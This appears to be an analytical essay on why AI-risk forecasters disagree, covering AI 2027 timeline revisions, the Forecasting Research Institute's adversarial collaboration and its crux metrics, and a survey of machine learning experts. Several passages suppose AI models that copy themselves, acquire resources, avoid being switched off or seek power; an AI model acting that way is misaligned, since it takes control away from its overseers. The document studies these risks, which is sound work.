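The *AI 2027* forecasts have changed several times, in both directions. In December 2025, a new version of the model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

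They also grade their scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and by August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent. An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent figure hid the most important number, the speed-up of AI research, which by the AI Futures Project's own estimate had reached only 17 per cent of what it had predicted. The project replied that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping when it wrote the scenario, so the grade was arguably too harsh. That is a fair point about the rate of change, but a mistake about the level of the speed-up also matters, because the speed-up is what is supposed to turn a normal technology into an abnormal one.

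In August the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government action to slow it down. This makes the forecasts harder to compare with Narayanan and Kapoor's, which are partly about what governments and other institutions will do.

Narayanan has changed his position on one premise, or at least how he describes it. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to RSI. In the keynote, he said that companies could achieve it in the laboratory but it wouldn't immediately put people out of work. He also pointed out that people use the term for very different things. It could mean a system that automatically tries small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, or a system that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects something like the first soon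 and thinks the second is a long way off.

The first kind of RSI is not a crux for him, since he now expects it and hasn't changed his conclusion. The second kind may be one, because he said his framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by RSI. In 2025 he and Kapoor had already conceded that RSI would make it more likely that they were wrong.

According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also gave a more ordinary test in an interview, saying he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 he was still arguing that agents were too unreliable to automate important work without supervision. A working assistant would be a crux for him but not for the *AI 2027* team, who had already agreed that AI might be failing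 to book flights in 2029.

The tests of open-ended research are more promising, because both sides care about the result. But Kapoor and Narayanan have said that even if agents learn to do this research well, shortages of computing power or real-world data might still hold AI back. Before the next round of tests, somebody should ask them how good the agents would have to be before they expected strong AGI within a decade, and ask Kokotajlo how long the agents would have to keep failing before he stopped expecting it.

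## An eight-week search for cruxes on existential risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to spend eight weeks finding out why. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, often with a neutral moderator, and agree in advance what evidence would shift each side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

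FRI had held a forecasting tournament in 2022, where the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, so FRI gave a smaller group more time and help.

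Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on a private forum and in video calls, and the sceptics also questioned outside experts.

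Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than expected.

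Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When FRI asked the sceptics and the concerned group for the best arguments on each side, each group's list of the other side's arguments largely matched the other side's own list. The result isn't unusual either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly outside AI, and reports that the projects usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem but no clear winner. However, all 29 had completed a project, so the paper leaves out people who gave up on one.

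### Measuring a crux

FRI's staff and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made forecasts on the most promising ones. Nearly all of these were events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. Each participant gave a probability for each event and a probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

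Value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. With C for the crux and U for the catastrophe:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The base-10 logarithms give a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent more weight than it would have in percentage points. This matters when half the participants have forecasts close to zero.

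Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and the chance of a crux happening at 20 per cent. If the crux happens, the forecast falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7 per cent. The KL divergence is 0.0536 for the fall and 0.0025 for the rise, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. The most informative possible question, whether the catastrophe happens, has a VOI of 0.244 for this person. The crux therefore has about 5 per cent of the maximum VOI, which is roughly the share that the median concerned participant got from their best question. For sceptics the share was nearly 10 per cent, but they had much less uncertainty to remove.

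Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer:

VOD = D − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

D is the distance between their probabilities of catastrophe, calculated as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The weight w combines their two probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

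A consistent forecaster can't expect their forecast to rise or fall on average. The participant in the example is already at the weighted average of the two possible later forecasts, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. One sceptic had guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. During a call, the sceptic realised that the forecast must therefore already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

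Under this rule, if two people give a crux the same probability, its VOD can't be positive, however strongly they both react to it. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely it is. CFAR's definition of a double crux likewise requires a statement that the two people disagree about.

### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, an evaluator would find that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The question named ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, but a similar organisation would also count. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 25 per cent. It was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant,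 while the next question was best for only seven.

The researchers illustrate it with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

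The compromise probability is 22.17 per cent. On the logarithmic scale, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35 per cent, and reducing the 22.7-point gap by that share gives the published figure of 21.48 points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7. Either way, the best shared crux that 22 people could find in eight weeks was expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

Whether the evaluator finds the abilities before 2030 isn't really a double crux for this pair. Blake's estimate hardly changes either way, and a finding would leave the two further apart. The expected convergence comes from Yael, who would be less worried if 2030 arrived without one. The median sceptic would respond to a finding more than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but thinks it so unlikely that this adds little to the expected convergence.

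The concerned participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would be mildly good news because somebody would have caught the problem in a test. One sceptic objected that a model might barely have the three abilities, and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary pointed out that one of the detailed criteria would be much harder to meet than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware, so the answer to the question could still be no even if an evaluator found something quite alarming.

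### Questions that moved one side, or nobody

Apart from that question, the two groups' best questions differed. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment. The sceptics' included whether people would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether developers would have to shut down an AI for seeking power.

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, this was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5 per cent or more by 2030, and for concerned participants, whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The second question would not move the median sceptic at all, and it pushed the groups further apart than any other. Riley, a concerned participant who started at 30 per cent, would drop to 15 if the researchers halved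 their estimates and rise to 33.8 if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001 per cent either way.

The answers to such questions predict a change of mind without explaining it. A superforecaster who learns in 2030 that other superforecasters have become worried can infer that something persuaded them, but not what. In CFAR's terms, the answer is a new S, so the search for a crux has to start again.

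Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. Both sides considered instrumental convergence important, but this question about it was badly worded. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on who was judging.

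For the concerned group, the most informative question was about economic growth up to 2070. The concerned group gave a 43 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 per cent. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would do neither. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control powerful AI. People who argue about whether AI will transform the economy may not have checked whether they agree on what that would mean for the risk.

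### How the questions stand in late 2026

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and an early answer to some of them would change little. One was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The concerned group gave this a 10 per cent chance, and the sceptics gave it 20 per cent.

Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve such a problem, and neither expected a solution to change their view of the risk much. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20 per cent if AI solved one and about 24 per cent if it didn't. The median sceptic's figures were 0.12 and 0.10 per cent.

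They might not really react so calmly. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts because of political attention to AI. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37 per cent. After about an hour on a slightly revised version, it was 17 per cent, lower than the group's forecast without any disasters.

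In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up which found that both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to results that then happened. This should make people more cautious about the superforecasters' short-term AI forecasts. It is much weaker evidence about extinction by 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far success at short-term forecasting should increase trust in long-term forecasts.

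A journal version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, rather than the "potential and pitfalls" mentioned in the 2024 subtitle.

### Sorting the long-term disagreements

Because events before 2030 explained so little, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for longer-term reasons and found four. To sort them, let K be AI that is far more capable than people in every relevant domain. The general claim is that K systems cause an existential catastrophe, because they pursue goals that conflict with human survival and people can't stop them. The classification is that developers will build K systems by 2100.

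| What they disagree about | Where it belongs | A related forecast: concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon AI will far surpass people | Classification | AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future in 2045 | 2450 |
| How often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction | General claim | 12% chance that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% |
| Whether killing everyone will stay difficult | General claim | 32% chance that AI kills over 60% of people by 2100 | 1% |
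| How well society will respond | Neither: an unstated premise | 4% chance that powerful AI exists by 2100 but isn't widely used | 20.4% |

The forecasts are group medians, and none isolates a single reason for the disagreement. But the third row suggests that the groups aren't divided mainly over how hard it would be to kill the last survivors, because they remain far apart on a disaster that leaves many people alive.

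The sorting also depends on how we define K. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains, judged by cognitive performance. The sceptics gave it a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88 per cent. If K is powerful AI, then, the two sides agree about the classification. Dividing each group's final risk forecast by these figures gives a rough chance of catastrophe given powerful AI of 0.13 per cent for the sceptics and 23 per cent for the concerned group. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about the general claim.

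If K is AI that replaces people as the main force in the world, the classification is also in dispute, and the sceptics' median date is four centuries later. They expected a long tail of jobs that still need a person, slow progress in robotics, and a good deal of powerful AI that nobody finds worth the cost. One of them, James, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. That comes close to answering one of the conditional questions used in double crux, since he would worry given enough time for such AI to appear and go wrong.

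Some of the 405-year difference may come from how participants understood "displaced", though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced people if they chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served them well, or if they gradually became AI themselves. Participants who answered this differently would have given different dates even if they expected the same future.

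The same reader thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than some extremely bad outcome, and found the focus on extinction misleading. The forecasts give this some support. When the researchers asked about a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population and widespread misery, the median forecast for the next thousand years was 40 per cent in the concerned group and 30 per cent among the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made the sceptics' estimate its main point.

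But this question changed both the range of outcomes and the period. For the wider set of disasters before 2100, the median was 35 per cent in the concerned group and 7.6 per cent among the sceptics. Broadening the outcomes therefore reduced the ratio between the groups from more than 150 to less than five, but left a gap of 27 points. Extending the period to a thousand years closed most of that gap, because the concerned group expected trouble mainly in this century and the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium, so people can agree about the thousand-year risk and still disagree about whether to do anything urgent now.

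### A disagreement about the form of the argument

The participants also disagreed about how much to trust forecasts that rest on several steps of theory, a question the premises don't cover. Sceptics tended to distrust all such forecasts. Their most common objection was that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. The concerned participants were more willing to follow such an argument to its conclusion, and doubted that history offered a useful comparison for the arrival of something cleverer than people.

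A concerned participant called Teshi described two habits of reasoning. Under "default-success", a forecaster lists the things that must go wrong and multiplies their probabilities. Under "default-failure", the forecaster lists what must go right. With four steps at 50 per cent each, the first habit gives a 6 per cent chance of extinction and the second gives 94. People choose which list to write before they consider any premise. Carlsmith's list of premises follows the first habit, and the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues follow the second.

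Distrust of theory can also stop every premise from being a crux. Suppose a sceptic sees an argument for a 30 per cent risk. She thinks about one in fifty arguments of this type deserves belief, and otherwise relies on a historical rate of 0.1 per cent. Her estimate is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.7 per cent. Her opponent then finds strong new support for a premise, which doubles the argument's figure to 60 per cent. Her estimate rises only to about 1.3 per cent, because she gives the argument very little weight. She isn't being stubborn, and she may have understood everything he said.

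The project contains a real case of this. Both groups gave a 5 per cent chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would put the risk at only 2 per cent, while the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. Part of the reason may be that the concerned side would choose the judges, but the result also fits the sceptics' tendency to react more to demonstrations, such as an evaluator catching a model misbehaving, than to theory.

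To make progress, the two sides would have to argue about the one-in-fifty figure. They could collect past predictions that rested on several steps of theory, from physics as well as failed prophecies about technology, and count how many came true. They would soon be arguing about which cases are comparable, but that is at least the right argument to have. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a related study of whether people who trust theoretical arguments are better or worse at forecasting. If those people were much better, a sceptic would have a reason to take the premises more seriously.

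### Tools and agents in a survey of experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a survey to look for the sources of that disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and at most ten were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale and reported how well they knew certain technical terms. Each then read a short passage, chosen at random from four, and rated the statements again.

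Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off if they misbehave. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters group correlated answers rather than respondents, many of whom may hold some beliefs from each. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned, while 43 per cent thought the risks overstated.

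This looks like the dispute between Karnofsky and his critics, but the survey can't establish that the classification causes the whole disagreement. Someone might call AI a tool because they already think it is safe, or their profession could shape both answers.

The group averages don't favour the first explanation either. Safety researchers and academics differed by only half a point on the five-point scale over whether AIs will be tools. If the dispute were mainly about the classification, that gap should be much larger. They differed by 1.6 points over whether we can always turn AIs off, almost as much as over whether the risks are overstated. These figures are rough because there were so few safety researchers, but they suggest that the main disagreement is about control, which belongs with the general claim or with an unstated premise about prevention.

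Field suggests that another cause may be sceptics' unfamiliarity with the research. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, and may have been more likely to answer the email. The short passages had no clear effect on anyone's views.

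FRI's project was a tougher test of the same idea, using forecasters instead of machine learning researchers. Its sceptics read the arguments, discussed them for weeks and could repeat them accurately, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 of a percentage point. Ignorance may still explain some of the doubt among Field's respondents. Researchers could test whether the classification explains more by asking those who call AI a tool whether they would still think the risks overstated if it had goals of its own.
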